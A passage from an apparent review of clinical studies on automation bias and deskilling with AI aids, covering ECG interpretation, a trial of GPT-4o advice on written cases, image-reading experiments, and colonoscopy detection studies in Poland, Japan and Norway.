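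The physician who ordered the ECG left the false diagnosis uncorrected in 92 of those 382 patients (24%). As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding, and 90 had unnecessary tests. The 39 were 10% of all patients with a false computer diagnosis and 42% of those whose physicians missed the error.

This study involved real patients and a real program's mistakes, unlike experiments with altered advice. But it had no comparison with unaided readings, so some physicians might have made the same error anyway. Rosbach and colleagues list work by Bogun among the studies of overturned correct judgements, but these hospital records can't show that any physician had the right answer first. The study also left out tracings on which the computer had missed atrial fibrillation, so it didn't measure omission errors.

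Physicians in Swedish primary care accepted more of the computer's false diagnoses than physicians in a hospital study did. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019), the computer had diagnosed one of these rhythms in 988 patients and was wrong in 89 (9%). Physicians accepted the mistake in 36 of the 77 cases where their own interpretation was on record (47%). Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, though their records showed no major bleeding. Lindow and colleagues cite the hospital study, by Hwan Bae, in which physicians left 15% of false diagnoses uncorrected.

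The share of uncorrected errors therefore ranges from 15% to 47% for nearly the same diagnosis on the same kind of tracing. Lindow and colleagues suggest that primary-care physicians need such broad knowledge that nobody can expect them to be expert ECG readers.

The order of the studies can also reverse with the way the errors are counted. The Swedish physicians accepted false diagnoses about twice as often as Bogun's, but their software made fewer of them. For every 1,000 patients with a computer diagnosis, Bogun's physicians left about 85 with an uncorrected false one, and the Swedish physicians left about 40. (Bogun's patients often had several ECGs, which gave the computer more chances to be wrong about each of them.)

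Lindow and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Tsai that did have an unaided comparison. Internal medicine residents interpreted two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's diagnosis and one without. When the computer was wrong, they interpreted 48% of the tracings correctly with its diagnosis and 57% without it. The wrong diagnosis therefore accounted for only 9 percentage points of their 52% error rate. When the computer was right, its diagnosis raised their accuracy from 53% to 68%.

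### Written cases with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* provides a comparison in which the aid did not read images. In this trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians who had taken a course on AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, alongside their usual resources. Half of them received the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases.

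Three physicians blinded to group assignment scored the participants' reasoning. The mean score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The 73.3% average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it includes the three cases with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it would have scored about 62% on the other three, a fall of 23 points instead of 12. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model. If the other 30% were unaffected, the fall among those who saw the wrong advice would be about 33 points.

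Nobody worked without the aid, so part of the fall may come from the loss of useful advice. That part may be small, since access to GPT-4 hardly changed physicians' scores on written cases in Goh's earlier trial. But that trial involved different physicians using an older model in a different way, so it is only weak evidence.

### Six tasks side by side

The table sets one result from each of six tasks next to the others.

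| Task | Study | Measure | Result with wrong advice | Readers | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms rated correctly | 20% to 46%, depending on experience | 27 radiologists | No |
| Chest X-ray | Prinster and colleagues | X-rays diagnosed correctly | 24% to 26%, depending on the explanation | 220 physicians | No |
| Pathology slides | Rosbach and colleagues | Correct judgements overturned, as a share of all aided estimates | 7% | 28 pathology professionals | Yes |
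| Electrocardiograms | Bogun and colleagues | Patients whose false computer diagnosis stayed uncorrected | 24% | Physicians who ordered the ECGs | No |
| Prescribing alerts | Lyell and colleagues | Safe drugs left out after a false alert | 64% | 120 medical students | Yes (7% with alerts off) |
| Written cases with a language model | Trial in Pakistan | Reasoning score over six cases, three with wrong advice | 73% | 22 physicians, compared with 22 who had sound advice | No |

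The table gives mixed support to the claim about images. Readers gave wrong answers on 54% to 80% of the mammograms and about 75% of the chest X-rays. But the lowest figure in the table, 7%, also comes from an image task, and the 64% for prescribing alerts falls within the range for mammography.

The prescribing figure is also better evidence of reliance, because the students seldom left out the safe drug when the alerts were off. False alerts raised the error rate by 52 to 66 percentage points, depending on the type of scenario. The mammography and chest X-ray experiments had no unaided readings, so an equivalent increase can't be calculated for them.

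A fairer comparison uses only experiments with an unaided condition and measures how far correct answers fell, relative to that condition, when the advice was wrong. They fell by 61% with false prescribing alerts, 56% when prescribing alerts were missing, 45% for cancers that the Nottingham aid missed, and 15% for cases of respiratory failure assessed with Jabbour's biased model.

For ECGs, the answer depends on which experiment is used. Tsai's residents lost 16% of their correct answers, while the readers in Hillson's experiment lost 57%. That difference is almost as large as the one between the highest and lowest figures for all the tasks.

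This calculation corrects for different baselines, but the experiments still differ in other ways. The prescribers were students, while the Nottingham readers were specialists. The researchers also chose the errors differently, and those in some tasks may have been more obvious and so easier to reject. Still, none of these figures gives a good reason to rank image reading first.

### One set of decisions, several rates

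*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged from X-rays whether 50 knees showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI program and once without. The students had no medical training, so their results are weak evidence of how far radiologists rely on AI. But the researchers recorded each student's diagnosis both before and after the program's output appeared, so the same decisions can be counted in several ways.

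The program was wrong on 15 of the 50 images, according to the labels in the public dataset. Baltay and colleagues report over-reliance as 15.6%, the share of all aided readings in which students agreed with a wrong output. Because only 30% of those readings included a wrong output, students agreed with the program 52% of the time when it was wrong.

Students agreed with a wrong output in about 398 of the 2,550 aided readings, but they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 59. In at least 85% of the agreements, then, the student had already made the same mistake, so the program did not cause most of the agreement. The 59 changes are 2% of the aided readings, or at most 8% of those with wrong output.

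So the rate for these students could be 52%, 16%, 8% or 2%, depending on what is counted. The wrong answers in the chest X-ray experiment correspond to the 52%, and the 7% from pathology corresponds to the 2%. On that last measure, the pathologists overturned their correct judgements about three times as often as the students did. The comparison is still uneven, because the pathologists made their two estimates at least two weeks apart, while the students answered twice in a row.

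Baltay and colleagues also found that the over-reliance rate depended on who decided the right answers. They asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to regrade the images, and this panel rated 23 of the 50 as doubtful, a grade between normal and arthritic. On the other 27, over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 7.8% of readings, which was 35% of the readings with wrong output. Just over half of the fall came from leaving out the doubtful images, and the rest came from relabeling five of the 27.

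The panel's grades were not necessarily better, since its members often disagreed before discussing the cases. The prescribing experiment had much less of this problem because it used drugs that were clearly unsafe for the patient. An image experiment with many borderline cases may count a reader as misled when other experts would have agreed with her.

### The same measures in four tasks

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by applying the same formulas to four experiments. It reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups it describes add up to 314 people. Some of the data probably also appear in the work on underreliance by Cabitza and colleagues, which covers the same tasks and shares authors with this paper.

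In each experiment, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the aid's output and then gave a final answer. Campagner and colleagues measured automation bias by comparing how often a correct first judgement gave way to wrong advice with how often it survived:

automation bias = [o / (N − o)] / [k / (N − k)]

Here o is the number of correct judgements that clinicians abandoned after wrong advice, k is the number they kept despite wrong advice, and N is the total number of decisions. Suppose that, in 100 decisions, wrong advice contradicts a correct judgement 20 times, and the clinician abandons the judgement 4 times and keeps it 16 times. The result is (4/96) / (16/84), or about 0.22. A value above 1 would mean that clinicians abandoned correct judgements more often than they kept them when the advice was wrong.

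The second measure, self-anchoring bias, works the same way for correct advice. It compares how often clinicians kept a wrong first answer with how often they corrected it.

The values for the four tasks were:

- **ECGs** (21 clinicians, 20 tracings): automation bias 0.30, self-anchoring bias 0.96.
- **Endoscopy** (274 clinicians, up to 90 video clips): 0.21 and 1.90.
- **Spinal X-rays** (7 orthopaedists, 12 images): 0.19 and 0.20.
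- **Knee MRI** (12 radiologists, 120 scans): 0.02 and 6.94.

Automation bias was higher for ECGs than for scans or endoscopy video. In all four tasks, clinicians kept a correct judgement more often than they gave it up. The clinicians differed far more in how often they ignored correct advice, which the radiologists reading knee scans did most.

The readers and the aids, rather than the tasks, may explain these differences. The ECG readers were correct on 56% of tracings before they saw the advice, compared with 79% for the knee radiologists. They also had the least accurate aid, at 70%, and the researchers had made 40% of its written explanations incorrect or not fully relevant. Less skilled readers given misleading explanations might have shown the same bias on knee scans.

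Some of the values are also uncertain, and Campagner and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the comparison across tasks. The spinal X-ray experiment produced only 84 readings, and if its aid was wrong on about a fifth of them, the result depends on fewer than 20 readings. The 0.02 for knee scans conflicts with their breakdown of the same experiment, which divides the radiologists into four groups by specialisation and by whether they saw heatmaps. Automation bias in those groups ranges from 0.06 to 0.22, so the overall value should lie in that range, perhaps near 0.1, which would still be the lowest of the four tasks.

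All four tasks are visual, so the experiments can't show whether images create more reliance than text. Clinicians also committed to an answer first, so the experiments couldn't measure what happens when an aid discourages them from searching.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Pálfi in which general practitioners estimated patients' cancer risk with AI advice. The practitioners' mean weight of advice was about 0.54, close to the 0.51 that Rosbach and colleagues found for tumour-cell estimates on slides. The two figures come from different formulas, so the similarity may be accidental. Still, this rough comparison doesn't support the idea that clinicians rely much more on advice about images than on other advice.

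### What may matter more than the image

Some features of a task don't depend on whether it uses images or text. For example, the clinician may have to search for something, as in mammography, or only assess what is already in view, as in Rosbach's pathology experiment.

A prescriber also has to search to notice a dangerous drug that triggered no alert, and missing output did considerable harm both in prescribing and in the Nottingham experiment. False alerts misled most of the students, but false marks did not make the Nottingham readers recall more women. The need to search may therefore explain why missing output is dangerous in both tasks, but it can't explain why people respond differently to false output.

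*Augmentation or erosion?* divides diagnostic work into perceptual tasks and open-ended reasoning. It finds good evidence from randomised trials that AI improves performance on perceptual tasks, but the one trial of open-ended reasoning it identified showed no improvement. These findings concern benefit, but for harm from wrong output the review cites both the mammography experiments and the trial in Pakistan, so it doesn't show that either kind of task is safer. A language model may even be more persuasive than an image-reading tool, because it can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis, which NEJM Clinician calls a fluency trap.

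How often the aid is wrong could matter more than either division. The Swedish ECGs came from 31 health centres over about six months, and each centre averaged about 32 computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter, about 3 of them false. A physician there could accept many correct diagnoses before seeing a wrong one, and might never learn that it was wrong. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, which gave participants more chances to become suspicious.

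Experiments with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how readily clinicians accept a rare one. The underestimate could be greatest for screening, where both the disease and the aid's misses are uncommon. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Heudel's report links stronger automation bias to time pressure and to interfaces that encourage users to accept the output by default, as well as to the rarity of errors. Any of these can occur with an image, a tracing or a drug chart. None of the experiments in the table compared an aid that was rarely wrong with one that was often wrong, so they can't separate the effect of rarity from that of the task.

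A second source of information should also help, if the clinician uses it. In the Swedish study, physicians consulted a cardiologist about nine of the false diagnoses, and all nine were corrected. If those nine are among the 41 recorded corrections, physicians who decided alone accepted 36 of 68 false diagnoses, or 53%. But those who asked for help had probably already begun to doubt the computer, so the consultation may not fully explain the corrections.

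The prescribing students and the physicians in Pakistan also had other sources to consult, yet wrong advice still lowered performance in both experiments. One possible reason is that an aid can make people feel too sure to check. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a crossover study by Ong in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

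The second source for checking an image is often another reader, who may be just as unsure. The panel that regraded the knee X-rays was unsure about almost half of them. But a clear fracture may be easier to check than an unfamiliar drug interaction.

An automatic second check happens even when the first physician has no doubts about the diagnosis. In Sweden, every patient who starts anticoagulants goes to a specialised service. Of the 12 patients who started them because of a false diagnosis, 5 later received the correct diagnosis, either from that service or during other follow-up. Lindow and colleagues propose that expert ECG readers at the service review the tracings.

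## Whether unaided colonoscopy got worse after AI was introduced

A study of Polish colonoscopies started much of the debate about whether clinicians who use an AI aid get worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported that experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards.

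A commentary published with the study called it the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). Lenharo (2026) wrote in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the evidence suggests deskilling is starting to happen in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues concluded more cautiously that exposure to AI might reduce unaided detection.

### Four Polish clinics

The four clinics were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in screening colonoscopy. Each introduced ENDO-AID, a CADe program made by Olympus, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The trial assigned each date to AI or no AI, and the equipment turned the aid on or off automatically. This affected everyone examined that day, including patients outside the screening programme who came because of symptoms or for follow-up. Budzyń and colleagues studied these diagnostic patients.

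The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the AI aid was introduced with those from about three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the aid. They also excluded endoscopists who had not worked in both periods and patients with inflammatory bowel disease, earlier bowel surgery or a known lesion. That left 795 examinations before and 648 after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

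Assigning dates at random makes the AI days comparable with the non-AI days in the second period. However, the main result compares the second period with the first, and random assignment does not make those two periods comparable.

| Unaided examinations | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | 0.0089 |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.071 |
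| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.92 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 0.8% (6) | 1.2% (8) | 0.35 |

The ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

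The number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, though the change was not statistically significant. This average is a noisier measure than the share of examinations that found any adenomas, because a few patients have many. Patients with at least one adenoma had 1.91 on average before AI was introduced and 1.92 after, so the whole decline came from the growing share of examinations that found none (0.284 × 1.91 = 0.54 before, and 0.224 × 1.92 = 0.43 after).

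Advanced adenomas are more likely to become cancer, however, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed. If endoscopists were missing more growths, they were apparently missing the less dangerous ones. But the averages correspond to only about 49 advanced adenomas before AI was introduced and 41 after, so a moderate fall could easily have gone undetected.

### Where the fall occurred

The ADR fell at all four clinics, but by very different amounts.

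| Clinic | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Without Clinic 3, the combined rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%. This drop is no longer statistically significant in a simple test, partly because fewer examinations remain.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that clinics with low rates had less room to get worse. They also mention regression to the mean, in which a clinic whose rate is high partly by luck tends to have a lower rate later. That could explain why Clinic 3's rate fell further than Clinic 2's. It doesn't explain why the rate fell for the four clinics as a group, since there is no sign that the researchers chose them for their high rates.

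The fall was also uneven among the endoscopists. The rate for the five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Four endoscopists found adenomas more often than before.

Budzyń and colleagues warn that most endoscopists performed too few examinations to be judged individually. Differences between them still matter for the main result. The statistical model allows endoscopists to start from different rates, but apparently not to change by different amounts. If a few people account for most of the change, the confidence interval is probably too narrow, because a different group of 19 endoscopists might include fewer people like them.

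### Different patients

After AI was introduced, the patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62) and more of them were men (45.4% instead of 38.0%). The change in age would tend to lower the adenoma detection rate, and the change in sex would tend to raise it. Across both periods, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, and in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women.

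Based on a rough estimate from these figures, the larger share of men should have raised the ADR by about half a percentage point, while a drop of 10 points in the share of patients aged 60 or over would have lowered it by about 2 points. That share would have had to drop by about 29 points to account for the whole fall in the ADR, which is unlikely given a three-year change in the median age.

The decline in ADR remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patient characteristics, with an odds ratio of 0.70 before adjustment and 0.69 after. When they divided patients by age and sex, the ADR fell by 6.7 to 8.1 points among younger women, older women and younger men. It rose by 1.6 points among older men, but the groups were small.

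The recorded differences in age and sex do not explain the result, but the adjustment is fairly crude. It divides patients by age only at 60, so a 61-year-old counts the same as an 85-year-old. It separates patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, from the rest, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. It also leaves out other influences on adenomas, such as smoking and family history.

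Budzyń and colleagues add that more patients had sedation in the second period. They say this would typically raise the ADR, making the fall more striking. Their own data give this little support, since the ADR was almost the same with sedation (25.9%) as without it (25.1%).

### More examinations

The study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, 734 of them with AI. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, suggested that endoscopists may have paid less attention to each examination because they were doing about twice as many. Fatigue or haste could lower the ADR, and the statistical model does not adjust for workload.

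However, the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists may therefore have done about as many colonoscopies in total as before.

Each of the four clinics contributed between 197 and 201 examinations to the first period. Such similar totals are unlikely to occur by chance, so the researchers may have collected about 200 from each clinic, although no such limit appears in the paper. If they did, the rise from 795 to 1,382 examinations does not measure a change in workload.

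The suspension may have mattered more by changing which patients came. Patients from a waiting list may have had less urgent problems than those the clinics were already seeing, and perhaps fewer adenomas. The share with alarm symptoms barely changed (12.5% before and 12.0% after), which is slight evidence against this. But the share with no known reason for the examination grew from 35.1% to 39.8%, and those patients could have differed in almost any way. Comparing December's examinations with those from January onwards would help show whether the suspension was responsible, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

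### No clinic without AI

All four clinics introduced the aid within three weeks of one another, so there was no clinic without AI in which to check whether detection also fell that winter. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, changes in the patients and seasonal variation as explanations that remain possible.

The AI-assisted colonoscopies offer a partial comparison because they took place in the same months as the unaided ones. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them (186 of 734), compared with 22.4% of the unaided colonoscopies in those months and 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. The difference from the earlier rate was not significant after adjustment (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02), but detection did not improve as expected.

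Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised the ADR by about 20% in relative terms. The same gain over the earlier unaided rate would have brought the aided rate to about 34%. But if a fifth fewer patients in the second period had an adenoma, the unaided rate would have been about 23% and the aided rate about 27%, not far from the actual 22.4% and 25.3%. A change in the patients, or anything else that lowered detection throughout the winter, could therefore produce both figures without any loss of skill.

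A loss of skill could also produce them, but the endoscopists would probably have had to show the camera less of the bowel wall, since the software can't mark a polyp that never appears on the video. If they had only missed more of the polyps on the screen, the software should have pointed out many of them, and the aided rate should have stayed near 28% or risen. They might have shown less of the wall by withdrawing the endoscope faster, but the study has no data on withdrawal time. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk told Science in Poland that the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or carried out the examination differently.

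The endoscopists' exposure to AI also seems small for a real loss of skill. The 734 aided examinations come to about 39 per endoscopist, not counting any aided screening examinations or any aided examinations among the first 100 at each clinic. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost skill at finding polyps that quickly.

Endoscopists' effort could have changed much faster than their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to an aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be bad for patients examined on days without AI, but the effect might disappear as soon as the clinic stopped using AI altogether, in which case it would not count as deskilling.

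Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the randomised trials of CADe may have exaggerated its benefit because using the aid had worsened unaided performance in the control group, as could have happened in MASAI. In their own data, comparing days with and without AI suggests that it raised the ADR from 22.4% to 25.3%, but comparing with the period before AI was introduced suggests no gain. The argument works only if exposure to AI caused the fall in unaided ADR. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the argument is hard to support without checking in each trial whether the control group's endoscopists had used the aid.

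### Criticism and replies

Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, has a major concern about differences between the patients examined before and after AI was introduced, and thinks the adjustment probably did not remove them all. She was also unsure whether the trial had randomised all the patients in the later unaided group. If staff could see which days had AI, they might have booked some patients accordingly, although the automatic switch makes such selection less likely during the examination itself.

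Her other reservation is that the overall unaided ADR was only 25.7%, so the result may not apply to American endoscopists, whose target is 35%. The patients' ages may explain part of that gap, since a quarter of them were 45 or younger.

In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute its meaning. They distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which clinicians practise the part of a task that a tool reliably handles less and give more attention to the other parts. An endoscopist with a polyp detector might watch the video less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel wall or to decide which growths matter. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is off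 or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular periods of work without it.

The recommendations are sensible whether or not the fall was real, but the Polish data provide little evidence of reallocation, which would require the endoscopists to have improved at something else. The study did not measure how much of the bowel wall they exposed, and the share of incomplete examinations rose from 0.5% to 1.2%, a difference of too few cases to mean much. The rate of advanced adenomas held steady, which could be because endoscopists concentrated on the more important growths, but could equally be due to chance.

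In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed out that the ADR does not count sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions, because they take more mental effort to detect, but said that nobody had yet tested this clinically. They described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

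### Three years in a Japanese hospital

A Japanese study suggested the opposite. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023, with CADe in half of the examination rooms. They matched 2,356 aided colonoscopies with 2,356 unaided ones on similar patients. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

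The study used cumulative summation, which keeps a running score that rises or falls according to whether each examination finds an adenoma. A decline in skill should eventually bend the curve downwards. Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before AI was introduced kept improving in unaided examinations, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That is too strong, because this study had no group without AI either. Endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm caused by the AI. The study also excluded novices, and its team included developers of the software, as the editorial acknowledges. The editorial wrongly says that the Polish fall was especially large among less experienced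 endoscopists. All 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced, and Budzyń and colleagues reported no such pattern.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and cancers without the aid than with it. They suggested that CADe draws endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group reported 31 invasive cancers without the aid and 16 with it, and argued that chance or unrecorded differences between the patients were more likely causes. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so endoscopists probably would not need help seeing them.

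This is a reasonable defence of the aid, but it weakens the study's evidence that unaided skill did not decline. If the matched patients still differed enough for one group to have twice as many cancers, the matching did not fully control for how much disease there was to find. Changes in the patients over the three years could then have affected the unaided detection rate too. Okumura's group concluded that the studies of deskilling so far differ too much in their periods, populations and methods to settle the question.

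### After the aid is taken away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for a lasting loss. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had CADe, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

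| Endoscopists | Before | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly differently after the AI was removed than before. The apparent gain of 4.4 points among the less experienced endoscopists mostly reflects which of them performed the examinations, as three with low detection rates did only 14 to 25 each in the last phase. Adjusting for differences between endoscopists gave an odds ratio of 1.03.

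The experienced endoscopists are the natural comparison with the Polish group. Three of them found polyps more often after CADe was removed, and three found them less often. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a lasting loss as large as the one reported in Poland is unlikely, but a somewhat smaller one remains possible. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive endoscopist may miss first. CADe did not improve the experienced endoscopists' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

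*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, describes the studies of deskilling as inconsistent. But the Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the aid on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian ones had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once the aid is gone. The Polish team could have tested this by following its endoscopists for longer, but Centrum.cz reports that it did not check whether the decline was reversible, and that changes in the patients complicated further follow-up.

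An aid could also stop less experienced endoscopists from acquiring a skill in the first place. The Norwegian results show no sign of this, but an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have offset some harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees in Poland and found that those who had learned with CADe had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences in ability or teaching could account for the result.

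### What the ACCEPT trial can add

ACCEPT itself is much larger than any of these studies. It plans to enroll about 220,000 participants in Europe and Japan, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*. The trial will compare adenoma detection with and without AI, and later how many people develop or die of bowel cancer. In February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on colonoscopy after a positive stool test, still described the trial as ongoing.

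The trial's main comparison will not settle whether AI causes deskilling, however large the trial is. If endoscopists elsewhere also alternate between days with and without AI, any loss of skill will affect the control group too. To detect that loss, researchers would need to assign some clinics or endoscopists to continue without AI and measure everyone's unaided detection before and after the others start using it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, which could also show whether unaided detection recovers, if each endoscopist spends long enough without AI.

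## Whether repeated use erodes skill in other reading tasks

If unaided detection fell in the Polish clinics, the cause matters to other clinicians who read with an aid, because an endoscopist who pays less attention on days without AI needs a different remedy from one who can no longer recognise a flat polyp. *Ontological deskilling* summarises an account by Heudel and colleagues in which clinicians practise less, leave more of the thinking to the machine and end up supervising it. Their account describes how an aid changes clinicians' work, but not which part of unaided reading gets worse.

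### Four possible causes

After repeated use of an aid, a reader may become worse at recognising abnormalities, search less of the image, make less effort when the aid is off, or trust her own judgement less. Each of these changes should produce different signs.

| Cause | Expected sign in unaided readings | Expected course once the aid is gone for good |
|---|---|---|
| Lost perceptual skill | She looks at the abnormality but doesn't recognise it | Lasts until she has practised again |
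| Narrower search | She never looks at it | May last as a habit |
| Less effort | She reads faster and makes every kind of miss | Ends within days |
| Lower confidence | She notices it but hesitates to report it | Ends as she finds out that she was right |

Gaze recordings can show whether an endoscopist missed a visible polyp by not looking at it or by not recognizing it. Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, tracked the eyes of seven trainee endoscopists and four medical students as they marked polyps. If a participant never fixated on a polyp, the miss was a gaze error. If the participant fixated on it but didn't mark it, the miss was a cognitive error. Orzeszko and colleagues cite this work as evidence that cognitive errors are more common. Cognitive errors should increase if using AI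 weakens endoscopists' ability to recognize polyps, and gaze errors should increase if it narrows their visual search. The method can't detect a third kind of miss, in which the endoscopist never brings the polyp into view.

To identify a change in confidence, researchers need to count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose a radiologist catches 80 of 100 cancers and recalls 10 of 100 healthy women. If she later catches 70 and recalls 5, she is more reluctant to call anything suspicious but can still tell cancer from healthy tissue about as well as before. If she instead catches 70 and recalls 15, she has become worse at telling them apart. In colonoscopy, an unsure endoscopist can remove a growth and have a laboratory identify it, so lower confidence is unlikely to explain a fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

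Effort should change with circumstances, so if readers do better when they know a colleague will check their unaided work, they still have the skill and were not using it fully. The ADR reflects how carefully endoscopists inspect the bowel wall, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, so it is probably sensitive to effort. A lower ADR therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone has become worse at recognising adenomas.

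A fall in performance that disappears within days suggests a change in effort or attention, while one that lasts suggests a loss of skill or a new search habit. If the Polish result is real, reduced effort or attention is a better explanation than lost skill for why the Norwegian endoscopists showed no significant fall after the aid was removed. But the Norwegian figures are averages over the whole period after removal, so they could hide a fall that lasted a few days.

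### Where endoscopists look when the aid is on

The idea that aids narrow visual search has some experimental support. Troya, Fitting and colleagues showed 29 colonoscopy clips to 21 physicians and nurses, 10 of them novices, in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022). Seventeen clips contained one polyp each, and the other 12 contained only false marks from the detection system. Participants watched every clip once with the marks and once without them, three weeks apart, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. The researchers had usable gaze recordings for 17 participants; the other four wore glasses that interfered with the eye tracker.

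| Median result | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time to report a polyp | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| False polyps reported | 4 | 6 |
| Distance the eyes travelled, all clips | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Distance the eyes travelled, clips without polyps | 369 cm | 330 cm |

Participants' eyes travelled about 7% less with the software, and 11% less in the clips without polyps. Troya and colleagues think participants were probably waiting for a mark to appear, and warn that someone who does this could miss a polyp the software doesn't mark.

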